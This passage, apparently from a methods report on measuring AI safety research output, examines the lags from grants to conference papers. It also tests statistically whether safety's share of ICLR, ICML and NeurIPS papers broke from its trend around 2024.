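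An existing team can start work once its funding is certain, but a new organization has to hire first. Employers rarely publish how long hiring takes. A reasonable guess is six months from grant to first day at work for one post, and a year for the core staff of a new organization. Researchers could replace these guesses with better estimates by comparing dated copies of each organization's team page with the dates of its grants.

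Fellowships have a more predictable calendar. Applications for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS closed in January, and the program ran from June through August. According to MATS, the main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and some fellows begin an extension of 6 to 12 months about two weeks later. In recent cohorts, about 80% of applicants for the extension got it. One large group of mentors reports that its fellows often receive funding to finish their projects after the program, usually as first or joint first author on a paper.

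Someone who applied in January 2026 might therefore submit a paper in early 2027. If the conferences keep roughly their 2024 calendars, the paper could appear at ICML in July 2027 or NeurIPS that December, 18 to 23 months after the application. If the program has places for the extra applicants, a surge in applications should precede any resulting surge in conference papers by about the same interval.

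PhD students take longer. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015) found that the average time to a degree in the biology graduate programs it studied had risen from 5.7 years for earlier students to 6.3 years for more recent ones. Recent students who published took an average of six years to produce their first lead-author paper. Machine learning students usually publish much sooner, but they still apply most of a year before they start, so a paper published in a student's second year comes out two to three years after the application.

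### From submission to publication

The year in a conference's name is a poor guide to when authors did the work. These are the dates behind the papers counted for 2024, from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers*:

| Conference | Papers due | Conference began | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 28 September 2023 | 7 May 2024 | 7.3 months |
| ICML 2024 | 1 February 2024 | 21 July 2024 | 5.6 months |
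| NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 6.6 months |

Authors of the 2024 papers thus submitted them between September 2023 and May 2024, and must have begun most of the research earlier.

The submission deadline for ICLR 2023 was 28 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT can't have prompted those submissions, so safety's low share of papers in 2023 is weak evidence that researchers ignored its release. The next deadline, for ICLR 2024, came ten months after the release.

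The 2024 jump is therefore consistent with a quick response to ChatGPT and GPT-4. It is also consistent with a response to the FTX Future Fund's grants from February to August 2022, since recipients had 13 to 27 months before the 2024 deadlines, long enough to hire people and finish a project. We can't distinguish these explanations by timing, but the affiliations are more informative. About two thirds of the safety papers before 2026 had no known link to a safety organization or funder.

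Rejection adds to the lag. ICML sent its decisions on 1 May 2024, which gave rejected authors three weeks to submit the same paper to NeurIPS. A paper accepted on this second attempt appeared in December instead of July. NeurIPS sent its decisions on 25 September, so a paper it rejected could not appear at any of the three conferences until 2025. Preprints avoid most of this wait, since NeurIPS lets authors post a paper publicly before or during review.

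### Elon Musk's gift in 2015

The Future of Life Institute's first grants program is unusually easy to trace. On 15 January 2015, CSER (2015), a Cambridge research center on existential risk, announced that Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. A week later, Galef (2015) posted the institute's own notice, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Most of the other dates come from the institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015).

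| Date | Event | Months since announcement of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2015 | Announcement of the gift | 0 |
| 22 January 2015 | Call for proposals | 0.2 |
| 1 March 2015 | Deadline for initial proposals | 1.5 |
| 17 May 2015 | Deadline for full proposals | 4 |
| 1 July 2015 | Announcement of the winners | 5.5 |
| 1 September 2015 | First payments and start of the grants | 7.5 |
| 18 December 2015 | Preprint of an early paper | 11 |
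| 31 August 2016 | End of the one-year grants | 19.5 |
| 14 October 2016 | Institute reports 45 publications | 21 |
| 31 August 2018 | End of the multi-year grants | 43.5 |

*AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that the institute received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million and invited about the top quarter to submit full proposals. In July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced awards of about $7 million over three years to 37 teams.

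A funding series could record the same program as $10 million in January 2015 or $7 million that July. It could also record payments spread over three years, because Musk required the Future of Life Institute to pay out his money evenly, at $2 million a year. Researchers had received just over $2 million by autumn 2015, according to the institute's *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016). The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave the total for the whole round as $6.5 million.

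A second funder's decision is even harder to date. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks, a year before the 2016 decision that people usually credit. Around May it told the institute to expect at least $1 million, and in late June it settled on $1,186,000. It completed the grant well after the selection had ended. The lag from decision to first papers varies by several months depending on which step counts as the decision.

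*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early paper that acknowledged a grant from the program. The researchers built a model that infers what people want from their imperfect choices and compared its conclusions with those of human volunteers. The preprint appeared three and a half months after the first payments, so they had probably started the research before the money arrived. The date of the first paper can therefore make the lag look too short.

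The 45 publications are a better guide. Thirteen months after the first payments, the program had produced more than one publication per team on average. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives a lower figure, 43, but counts only peer-reviewed papers, so output didn't necessarily fall.

Some of these papers might have appeared without the program. In a review 18 months after the projects began, Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. It had also become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued research already planned for other reasons. Such projects can produce papers especially fast because the work is already under way, so a short lag may mean that the grant changed very little.

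The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took eight months from call to awards, compared with just over five at the Future of Life Institute. It posted the call for its AI safety program, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023. Benton's *NSF invests $10.9 Million in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* (2023) gives 1 November as the date NSF announced the first awards. NSF chose 11 projects in that round, and a second deadline followed in January 2024, so projects started at different times even within this one program.

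### How long science grants take to produce papers

Much larger studies exist for other sciences. *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* followed 27,016 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded from 2008 to 2014. It found that the first paper appeared an average of 15 months after a project began. The average was 22 months for behavioral and social research and 14 months for the rest, partly because clinical trials and studies of people take longer.

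These grants produced 17 papers each on average, so most of their output came after the first paper. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, tracked the papers from NSF and NIH grants and found that output typically peaks two to four years after a grant starts. They followed grants from 2011 for 14 years. Only about a third of the NIH grants had produced at least half of their papers within two years, compared with about half of the NSF grants.

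*The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss research grants, estimated that funding led to about one additional article in each of the following three years. It attributes the lag to the time researchers need to train new staff and set up equipment. Clinical research can take far longer. In *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, the median time to publication was 6.3 years.

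Safety research on language models needs no patients and little laboratory equipment, so it should fall toward the fast end of this range. Researchers could measure its lags directly by comparing the date of each paper with the dates of the grants it acknowledges. NeurIPS requires a funding disclosure in the final version of every accepted paper, which helps identify those grants.

The number of papers can also start rising before funding does. *Toward the Assessment of Scientific and Public Health Impacts*, a study of 30 years of US asthma grants, found that publications rose sharply after a surge in funding but had already been increasing before it, perhaps because early results helped make the case for more money. The same could happen in AI safety if funders respond to promising papers. A rise in papers after a grant would then be partly a continuation of the trend that attracted the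 grant.

### Papers as a weighted sum of past money

Since one year's grants produce papers over several years, a single lag is too simple. A distributed-lag model treats this year's papers as a weighted sum of this year's money and the money of earlier years:

P(t) = b + w₀M(t) + w₁M(t−1) + w₂M(t−2) + … + wₖM(t−k)

P(t) is the number of papers in year t, M(t) is the money granted that year in millions of dollars, and b is the number of papers that would appear without any grants. Each weight is the number of papers that $1 million produces a given number of years after the grant. For example, w₂ is the number that appear two years later.

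Suppose that $1 million produces ten papers: one in the year of the grant, then two, three, two, one and one in the next five years. The average lag is 2.3 years. A funder has long given $10 million a year and doubles its giving in year 1. To keep the example simple, b is zero.

| Year | Grants ($ million) | Papers | Additional papers compared with previous year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | – | – |
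| 1 | 20 | 110 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 130 | 20 | 18% |
| 3 | 20 | 160 | 30 | 23% |
| 4 | 20 | 180 | 20 | 13% |
| 5 | 20 | 190 | 10 | 6% |
| 6 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Funding doubles at once, but the number of papers doesn't double until year 6, and nothing in the paper series identifies year 1 as the year funding changed. If chance moves the count up or down by 10 papers in a normal year, the first 10 extra papers won't stand out, and someone looking for the year of fastest growth will pick year 3.

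The Swiss study suggests a different set of weights, with zero for the year of the grant and equal weights for the next three years. Papers would then stay at 100 in year 1 and rise by about 33 a year until year 4. The rise is still gradual but starts a year later, so a compiler should try several plausible sets of weights before blaming or crediting a funder.

Estimating the weights from the AI safety data alone would be difficult, because the conference series has only eight yearly values and the example above needs six weights. A more sensible approach is to take the weights from research on other grants and check how much the answer depends on them.

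Steady growth makes the lag harder to estimate. If funding grows by the same percentage every year, the number of papers that depend only on that funding grows by the same percentage, whatever the lag. At 25% annual growth, for example, a one-year lag with 10 papers per $1 million gives exactly the same series as a two-year lag with 12.5 papers per $1 million. Researchers can tell the two apart only when the growth rate of funding changes, which is why sudden events such as the Future Fund's collapse are useful despite their other complications.

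The formula's weights also depend on whether money is measured as commitments or payments. A three-year commitment pays for much of its research in the second and third years, so the weights for commitments must include the delay before the money arrives. A payments series already reflects that delay, so including it in the weights would count it twice.

### The full chain

Adding the stages gives a rough range for the time from a funder's first conversation with a grantee to a conference paper. The hiring and research times are assumptions, and the rest come from the records above.

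| Stage, in months | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and approval | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Payment | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Hiring | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Research and writing | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Submission to conference | 5.6 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| Total | 9.7 | 25.7 | 43.3 |

Getting from the first conversation to a conference paper takes about ten months if an existing team gets a quick grant and the first conference it submits to accepts the paper. A preprint could appear after about four months. The process takes about three and a half years if a new organization abroad needs a complex grant and ICML rejects the paper before NeurIPS accepts it. Two years is a reasonable middle value.

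These are times to a first paper, and most of a large grant's output comes later. Grants that pay for PhD places can take longer than the range to produce one. If the students took as long as those in the biology study, their first lead-author papers could appear seven or eight years after the funder began its investigation.

For most purposes, using the full range of lags is better than shifting paper dates back by exactly two years. The first conversations behind a rise in conference papers in 2024 could have taken place any time from late 2020 to early 2024. This rules out Coefficient Giving's 2026 expansion as a cause, but it rules out very little that happened in the three years before the rise.

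### When the lag itself changes

Shifting paper counts back by a fixed number of years works only if the lag stays the same. In this invented example, a funder gives enough every year to produce 100 papers. Grants up to 2023 take two years to produce them, but research then speeds up, and grants from 2024 on take one year.

| Year of grants | Papers they produce | Year papers appear | Year a fixed two-year correction assigns |
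|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 2023 | 2021 |
| 2022 | 100 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 2023 | 100 | 2025 | 2023 |
| 2024 | 100 | 2025 | 2023 |
| 2025 | 100 | 2026 | 2024 |

Papers from two years of grants appear in 2025, so the count doubles to 200, then falls back to 100 in 2026. The fixed correction puts the doubling in 2023, when nothing changed. Anyone who trusted it would look for a cause in the wrong year, and would then have to explain a fall that didn't happen either. If the lag gets longer instead, the number of papers falls temporarily.

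Faster grantmaking can cause a similar temporary rise in funding. If Coefficient Giving shortened every investigation by three months, it would bring forward about three months' worth of grants, but only once. At its 2025 pace of $351 million a year, that would be about $88 million. This is a small part of the expected rise, since it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

The average lag can also change even if every stage takes as long as before. Suppose papers from established labs take one year and papers from PhD programs take four. If a funder divides its money equally between them, the average lag is 2.5 years. If it gives labs 80%, the average falls to 1.6 years.

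A fixed lag is acceptable in some settings. Qian and colleagues found very similar publication patterns for NSF and NIH grants that began in 2011, 2015 and 2020. There is less reason to expect a stable lag in AI safety, which has new funders, faster decisions and a growing share of papers from outside the field's own organizations. Language models may also speed up research. Recent NIH grants whose abstracts showed heavier use of language models produced about 5% more papers in the first year or two. But Qian and colleagues found no such link at NSF, and they don't claim that the models caused the increase at NIH.

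As a precaution, a compiler can estimate lags separately for each period and type of recipient. They can group grants by the year they began and record how many papers each group had produced after one, two and three years. If the recent groups reach the same number of papers sooner, the lag has shortened.

### Correcting for reporting delay

Reporting delay is easier to correct, as long as someone has saved old copies of the database. For each past quarter, the copies show what share of its eventual grants the database listed three, six or nine months later. The correction is

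corrected total = total listed so far / share usually listed by this point

Here is an invented example from a database saved on the last day of the year:

| Quarter | Months since quarter ended | Grants listed ($ million) | Share usually listed by then | Corrected total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 57 | 95% | 60 |
| Second | 6 | 52 | 80% | 65 |
| Third | 3 | 35 | 50% | 70 |
| Fourth | 0 | 15 | 20% | 75 |

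The listed grants fall by almost three quarters over the year, while the corrected ones rise by a quarter. But the corrected fourth-quarter total depends heavily on the estimate that the database contains 20% of that quarter's grants. If the share is 25%, the total is $60 million, and if it is 15%, the total is $100 million, so it is often better to leave out the newest quarter than to correct it.

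If large grants take longer to appear, the shares should be shares of dollars, not of the number of grants. They also need to come from a period when the funder published at the same pace, and Coefficient Giving's pace may have changed in 2026.

Another solution is to use a source that is incomplete in the same way every year. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) compared articles from early 2025 and early 2026. PubMed, an index of medical research, adds funding labels gradually, so newer articles can seem to have less NIH support. As a check, the paper used funding records that publishers supply instead. Those records identified only 42.7% of the NIH-funded articles in the 2025 comparison pool and 41.8% in 2026. They are suitable for comparing the two years because they missed almost the same share in each.

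Some delays affect only the date on an entry. The Future of Life Institute published its research priorities alongside the January 2015 call, but the preprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), was posted in February 2016. A count by preprint date would place the document after the grants it helped to guide. The institute's press release about the winners, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), is dated 1 July in its text and 28 October at the top of the web page. A script that collects page dates would put the announcement almost two months after the first payments, so the dates of the largest grants are worth checking by hand.

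## Testing whether a trend continued or broke

A structural break is a lasting change in a series' level or growth rate that its earlier trend doesn't predict. To test for one, a researcher fits a trend to the earlier data, extends it, and checks whether later values fall further from it than ordinary scatter would explain. The result can depend on the type of trend chosen, because data that depart from a straight line may still follow a curve.

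### Straight-line and exponential baselines

Steady exponential growth looks like a sudden take-off on a linear scale, and a test with a straight-line baseline can falsely indicate a break. Suppose a field has 10 papers in its first year and doubles every year, to 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. A straight line fitted to the first five years predicts 170 papers in the sixth, with a 95% interval of 53 to 287. The actual count of 320 is outside the interval, so the researcher reports a break. If the researcher repeated the test a year later with a line fitted to the first six years, they would find the break in year 7 instead.

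The opposite mistake is to fit an exponential curve to linear growth. If a field adds exactly 10 papers a year, its total rises from 10 to 50 over the first five years, and an exponential curve fitted to those totals predicts 84 in the sixth. The actual total is 60, so growth seems to have slowed even though the field still added 10 papers.

The count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS shows how much this matters in practice. The conferences accepted 9, 26, 31, 48 and 101 safety papers in 2019–2023, then 370 in 2024. An exponential trend is a straight line in logarithms:

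ln(papers) = a + b × year

Fitting this to 2019–2023 gives b = 0.545, which is growth of 72% a year, and a prediction of 166 papers for 2024. The prediction interval is

predicted ln(papers) ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of the yearly values from the line (0.238), n is the number of years (5), d is the distance from the middle year to the predicted one (3), and S is the sum of the squared distances of the fitted years from the middle year (10). The multiplier t is 3.18 because fitting a slope and an intercept to five years leaves three degrees of freedom. The margin is 1.095 in logarithms, or a factor of 3.0 in each direction, so the interval runs from 55 to 495.

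| Baseline fitted to 2019–2023 | Prediction for 2024 | 95% interval | Actual 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 105 | 33–177 | Far outside |
| Exponential | 166 | 55–495 | Inside |

The exponential is the better choice here, for reasons that don't depend on 2024. The straight line is too low at both ends of the period and too high in the middle, as expected when a line is fitted to an upward-bending curve. It also implies −19 papers in 2018 when extended backward.

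But a result inside the interval is only weak evidence that the trend continued, because almost any plausible result would have fallen there. After 101 papers in 2023, the interval ran from a 45% fall to a nearly fivefold rise.

The interval is so wide partly because the fit treats every year as equally informative. Chance can easily shift a count of 9 by a third, but it shifts a count of 101 by a much smaller fraction. Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, accounts for this. It predicts 164 papers when fitted to the same five years, with an interval of about 120 to 222 if each paper is an independent event. Papers aren't independent, since one research group may have several accepted in the same year. Widening the interval to match the scatter in 2019–2023 gives roughly 90 to 300, which still excludes 370.

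Even two exponential baselines give different results, because they treat noise differently. The Poisson version assumes that the underlying growth rate is steady and that most of the scatter comes from small counts. The first version lets the growth rate itself vary from year to year, and five years of data are not enough to estimate how much it varies.

### A break at a known date

The oldest standard test looks for a break at a date chosen in advance. *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) describes how to test whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. With one additional observation, this is equivalent to checking whether it falls within a prediction interval, so comparing 2024 with the exponential baseline above was a Chow test.

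With enough later years to fit a second line, the test works as follows:

1. Fit one line to the whole series and add up the squared distances of the values from it. Call the total R.
2. Fit separate lines before and after the date and add up their squared distances. Call these totals R₁ and R₂.
3. Compare the improvement in fit with the scatter that remains:

F = [(R − R₁ − R₂) / k] / [(R₁ + R₂) / (n − 2k)]

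Here k is the number of coefficients in each line, usually two (a level and a slope), and n is the number of observations. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F is never negative. The 5% threshold is the value that F would exceed one time in 20 if the trend had continued.

The result is exact in a short series only if the scatter is normally distributed, equally large before and after the date, and independent from year to year. The researcher must also have picked the date without looking at the series.

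### The conference series, 2019–2026

Safety's share of accepted papers is better than the number of papers for this test, because the lack of NeurIPS in 2026 affects it less. Fitted to the logarithm of the share, the trend for 2019–2023 is growth of 40% a year. Extending it gives these predictions:

| Year | Share if the 2019–2023 trend had continued | Actual share | Actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
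| 2024 | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 2.8% | 6.1% | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 4.0% | 8.3% | 2.1 |

In 2024, the share roughly doubled relative to its trend and stayed there. From 2024 to 2026 it grew by about 42% a year, almost the same rate as before. This looks like a single step up with no lasting change in the growth rate.

Chow's test nevertheless finds no break. One line through all eight years leaves R = 0.4077, and two separate lines leave R₁ + R₂ = 0.1223, so

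F = [(0.4077 − 0.1223) / 2] / [0.1223 / 4] = 4.7

The threshold is 6.9. If the trend had continued, chance alone would produce an F this large about 9% of the time.

A researcher could instead test for a step, keeping the growth rate the same on both sides. That model leaves 0.1226, barely more than the two separate lines, but needs one coefficient fewer:

F = (0.4077 − 0.1226) / [0.1226 / 5] = 11.6

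Now the threshold is 6.6, and the test finds a break. The estimated step is a factor of 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.6.

A third possibility is that growth became faster after 2023 without any step. This gives the worst fit of the three:

| What is assumed to have changed in 2024 | F | 5% threshold | Break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level and growth rate | 4.7 | 6.9 | No |
| Level only | 11.6 | 6.6 | Yes |
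| Growth rate only | 1.9 | 6.6 | No |

The first two rows describe nearly the same lines. Their results differ because Chow's test also checks for a change in growth rate, and there was almost none. It spreads the same improvement in fit over two coefficients, which halves the numerator of the F statistic, and leaves one fewer degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. With only eight years of data, this reverses the result, though it would hardly matter with 80.

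That result doesn't establish which model is right. A step is plausible if some event brought a group of researchers into the subject over one or two conference cycles. But choosing the step model because the growth rates turned out to match means using the data to pick the test, and the threshold of 6.6 doesn't allow for that. Three years of data also can't establish that growth was unchanged, because the 95% interval for annual growth since 2024 runs from about zero to 100%.

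The assumption of equal scatter across years is also doubtful. The three values since 2024 lie almost exactly on a line, perhaps because the counts are now in the hundreds, and including them makes the series look steadier than it was before 2024. Estimating the trend and scatter from 2019–2023 alone lowers the F statistic for a step to 7.5, which is below the threshold of 10.1 that applies with so few years.

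The conclusions do not depend on the 2019 share, which is based on nine papers, several of which may be misclassified. Without that year, the F statistic for a step rises to 14.7, against a threshold of 7.7, and the estimated step rises to a factor of 2.4. Chow's test still shows no break.

### When the data suggest the date

Someone who looks at a chart, sees a jump in 2024 and then tests 2024 has in effect tested every year and reported the best one. Here is the F for a step in each possible year of the conference series:

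| First year after the step | F (threshold 6.6) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1 | Down |
| 2021 | 7.0 | Down |
| 2022 | 1.1 | Down |
| 2023 | 0.2 | Up |
| 2024 | 11.6 | Up |
| 2025 | 0.5 | Up |
| 2026 | 0.0 | Up |

Two dates pass the test for a break. The second is 2021, when the share appears to fall by 45% relative to its trend. It does so because the trend line has a single growth rate, which the jump in 2024 pulls up. This makes the line too steep for the early years, so 2019 and 2020 look high. Someone who tested only 2021 could wrongly take the result as support for a theory about why safety research suffered that year.

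An F of 11.6 at a date fixed beforehand would occur by chance about 1.9% of the time. With seven dates to choose from, the chance that at least one reaches 11.6 is at most seven times that, or 13%. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap, but it could still be above 5%.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how to correct for searching a long series for the date of a break. The researcher calculates the statistic at every candidate date and compares the largest value with a threshold set for the largest of many. Andrews (2003) recalculated the thresholds with more simulations, in a correction under the same title. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series, the 5% threshold is 8.68 for a change in one coefficient and 11.72 for a change in two. For a known date in a long series, the thresholds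 are 3.84 and 5.99, so searching for the date roughly doubles the threshold.

The thresholds of 8.68 for a step and 11.72 for Chow's test hold only for long series and for explanatory variables whose behavior is stable over time. A time trend isn't stable, since it rises every year. Comparing the statistics with these thresholds therefore doesn't reliably confirm the earlier results, although it agrees with them. The statistic for a step is 11.6, above its threshold, and the equivalent for Chow's test, which is twice its F, is 9.3, below its threshold.

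An example in Hansen's 2012 lectures, *Structural Breaks*, shows how badly the thresholds can mislead. A model of US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, gave a largest statistic of 27. By Andrews's thresholds, the probability of a value that high without a break was 0.8%. When Hansen simulated data with no break, using the same explanatory variables, the probability was 10.6%. The model had about 200 observations, and the thresholds are far less reliable with only eight.

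The same approach would suit the conference series better than any published table. A researcher would generate thousands of artificial eight-year series with constant growth and realistic scatter, search each for its best break date, and count how many reach 11.6. These series should include the small counts of the early years.

A prediction made beforehand avoids the problem. The first year all three conferences had submission deadlines after ChatGPT's release was 2024, so someone could have written down in early 2023 that safety's share would step up in 2024. That person would have been right to use the ordinary threshold on the same data.

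#### How precisely a test can date a break

The date of a break may be uncertain even when the break itself is clear. In Hansen's data, fluctuations in US growth shrank sharply, and the best estimate of the break date is late 1983. One standard method gives a 90% interval of three calendar quarters in 1983. Another, designed to be reliable for smaller breaks, gives an interval from the end of 1980 to the end of 1993.

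A longer record doesn't help much to date a break. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that only the observations close to a break carry information about when it happened. Another 20 years of data at either end would improve the estimates of the two trends, but not the estimate of when one replaced the other. A larger break, or less scatter around it, would make that date more precise.

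Breaks near the end of a series are especially hard to establish, which is why the search leaves out the edges. Coefficient Giving's expected jump to more than $1 billion in 2026 is one example. Its own totals cover only three years, which give two growth rates, too few to show how much the rate normally varies. A longer record of past growth would provide a rough check. With seven earlier growth rates, the newest would be the highest of the eight one time in eight even if nothing had changed.

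### Several breaks

A series may break more than once. The Future Fund opened and collapsed within 2022, so a monthly series of grants might rise and then return to its old level. A test for one break can miss both breaks, because the average before any single date is close to the average after it.

Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed tests for multiple breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the dates that leave the least scatter around the fitted model, subject to a minimum length for each segment. One test then compares no breaks with a fixed number of them. Another checks whether adding one more break to those already in the model improves the fit by more than chance would.

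Adding breaks one at a time can stop too soon when two breaks cancel out. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a double maximum test, which tests for any break at all. It takes the largest statistic over every number of breaks up to some limit, usually five. The researcher then counts the breaks only if the result is positive.

These methods assume that the breaks are far enough apart for each segment to contain a reasonable share of the observations. Bai and Perron allow a trend when estimating break dates, but not in their original tests for whether breaks exist, so testing a growing series requires later versions of the tests or simulation.

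The conference series is much too short for these tests. Two breaks would divide its eight annual values into three segments. Fitting a separate line to each segment requires six coefficients, and the two break dates bring the total to eight estimated quantities, as many as there are values.

Monthly forum posts are more promising because LessWrong alone has more than 200 months of data, enough to look for several breaks, including the jump in AI posts in April 2022. The site's 2017 relaunch and 2026 change of moderation rules would probably also show up as breaks, so they are a useful check on whether the method works.

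Dividing the existing data more finely can't replace a longer record. Treating ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as separate series turns 8 values into 23, but the same researchers submit to all three, and an event that raises safety's share at one will probably raise it at the others. A test that treated the 23 values as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty.

### Correlation between successive years

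These tests all compare a possible break with the ordinary scatter around the trend. If that scatter is independent from year to year, a high year is as likely to be followed by a low one as by another high one. In a growing research field, the scatter often isn't independent. A large grant can raise output for three years, and a fashionable topic may attract extra papers for two. Several years in a row then lie above the trend for a temporary reason, and the test wrongly classifies them as a new level.

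For a long series, there is a rough rule for the size of the error. If the correlation between one year's deviation and the next is r, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, the variance of an average over many years is larger than the independent formula implies by a factor of

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the factor is 3, so an F of 11.6 should be about 3.9. Even r = 0.3 would reduce it to 6.3, just under the threshold for a step. The factor is different in a short series with a trend, but the example shows that a moderate correlation is enough to make a seemingly significant break insignificant.

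In the conference series, the deviations from the step model have a correlation of about −0.5, which would make the test too cautious. That estimate is very unreliable because it comes from eight values after fitting three coefficients, and most of it is due to the unusually high share in 2020.

With more data, researchers can estimate the correlation in the scatter and adjust the statistic for it, as Bai and Perron do. But the adjustment is uncertain, and Casini and Perron warn that tests can still find too many breaks when the correlation is strong. They suggest simulation as a possible remedy here too.

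In the extreme case, which statisticians call a unit root, deviations never fade. Each year's growth is partly random, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. Unusually high growth in one year therefore raises the series permanently, because there is no fixed trend for it to return to. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists three major advances in its field over the previous 15 years, one of which is tests that distinguish such a series from a trend with a break.

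Under this view, the only question about 2024 is whether its growth was unusual. Safety's share rose 2.7-fold that year. In the other six years it grew by an average of 45%, though it more than doubled in 2020 and fell in 2021. Based on those six years, the 95% prediction interval for one more year runs from a fall of 31% to a threefold rise, so it includes the 2024 rise. The jump could therefore be the largest of several random movements. Because every movement in such a series persists, the jump's persistence would not show that the trend broke.

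The evidence for a break in 2024 is therefore suggestive. For three years running, safety's share was about twice what its trend predicted, and the model that best matches this pattern detects a step. Other reasonable models don't, and the series is too short to choose among them. The tests don't support the claim that safety's share has been growing at a faster rate since 2024.

### Two old forecasts

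Another way to test whether a trend continued is to compare later data with a forecast made earlier by extending the trend. The forecaster couldn't have chosen the baseline to fit the later data.

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022) fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly AI grants from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by $9.3 million a year and implied grants of $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. In 2025 the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, more than three times the forecast.

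The two figures cover different grants. Grilo used 107 published grants in one category of the database, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which included policy. The $351 million is the funder's own total, which includes fieldbuilding grants that Grilo's category would have missed and apparently leaves out policy. The closest match to Grilo's category is probably the $324 million that the public database lists for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2025. That is still three times the forecast, so the difference in definitions explains little of the forecast's error.

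The same line implies about $93 million for 2024, but McAleese counted $63.6 million of published AI safety grants for that year, so the forecast would have looked too high a year earlier. The count dates from January 2025, before the database was complete, but it is still hard to see a trend in these numbers that held until 2025 and then broke.

The line was an imprecise guide, accounting for only 42% of the variation in yearly grants. Its slope had a p-value of 0.114, which means that if there had been no trend, a slope at least this far from zero would have appeared about 11% of the time. Grilo misread this as about 90% confidence that giving had grown. The published slope and its standard error give a 95% interval for 2025 of roughly −$18 million to $228 million. Giving can't be negative, so the lower end is a sign that a straight line with constant scatter doesn't suit this kind of data.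 The comparable 2025 total is above the upper end.

After a commenter suggested taking logarithms, Grilo found that the sizes of individual grants fit a bell curve much better on a logarithmic scale. This check did not cover the yearly totals in the forecast, but totals dominated by a few very large grants are likely to be just as uneven.

Forecasters using their own judgment did no better. Charles (2021), in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the amount for 2025. Their combined estimate was $70.4 million in July 2022, and the last one before the question closed in May 2025 was $75.5 million.

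The second forecast, for staff, comes from McAleese's 2022 model, which projected 484 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety for 2025. The 2025 list has 604, or 25% more. That is growth of 26% a year since 2022 instead of the projected 17%, so the field seems to have grown faster than its trend.

But the 2025 list also counts 19 more organizations as active in 2022 than the original list did. If these additions were of average size for that group, about 10 people each, they account for roughly 190 of the 2025 total of 604. Under the original definition, the total would be near 415, and the forecast would have been too high. If the additions were half that size, the total would be about 510 and the forecast slightly too low.

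## Comparing a series before and after an event

Suppose safety's share of conference papers really did break from its trend in 2024. To say that ChatGPT caused the break, a researcher has to estimate a counterfactual that nobody can observe, namely what the share would have been if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

The simplest estimate of an event's effect assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without it. Health researchers call this design an interrupted time series and use it to judge new laws and treatments. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the design using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, the paper estimates that admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, fell 11% below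 the level expected without the ban.

That example is close to ideal because the ban started on a single day, its effect on the heart should appear quickly, and hospitals recorded hundreds of cases every month. But Italian hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could also have changed the number of recorded cases.

### The interrupted time-series regression

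The standard model fits one line before the event and another after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X + error

Y is the quantity of interest, T is time, and T₀ is the time when the effect should begin. X is 0 before T₀ and 1 from then on. The coefficients are

- β₀, the level of the series at T = 0
- β₁, its slope before the event
- β₂, the jump in level at T₀
- β₃, the change in slope after T₀.

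The counterfactual is β₀ + β₁T, the first line extended past the event.

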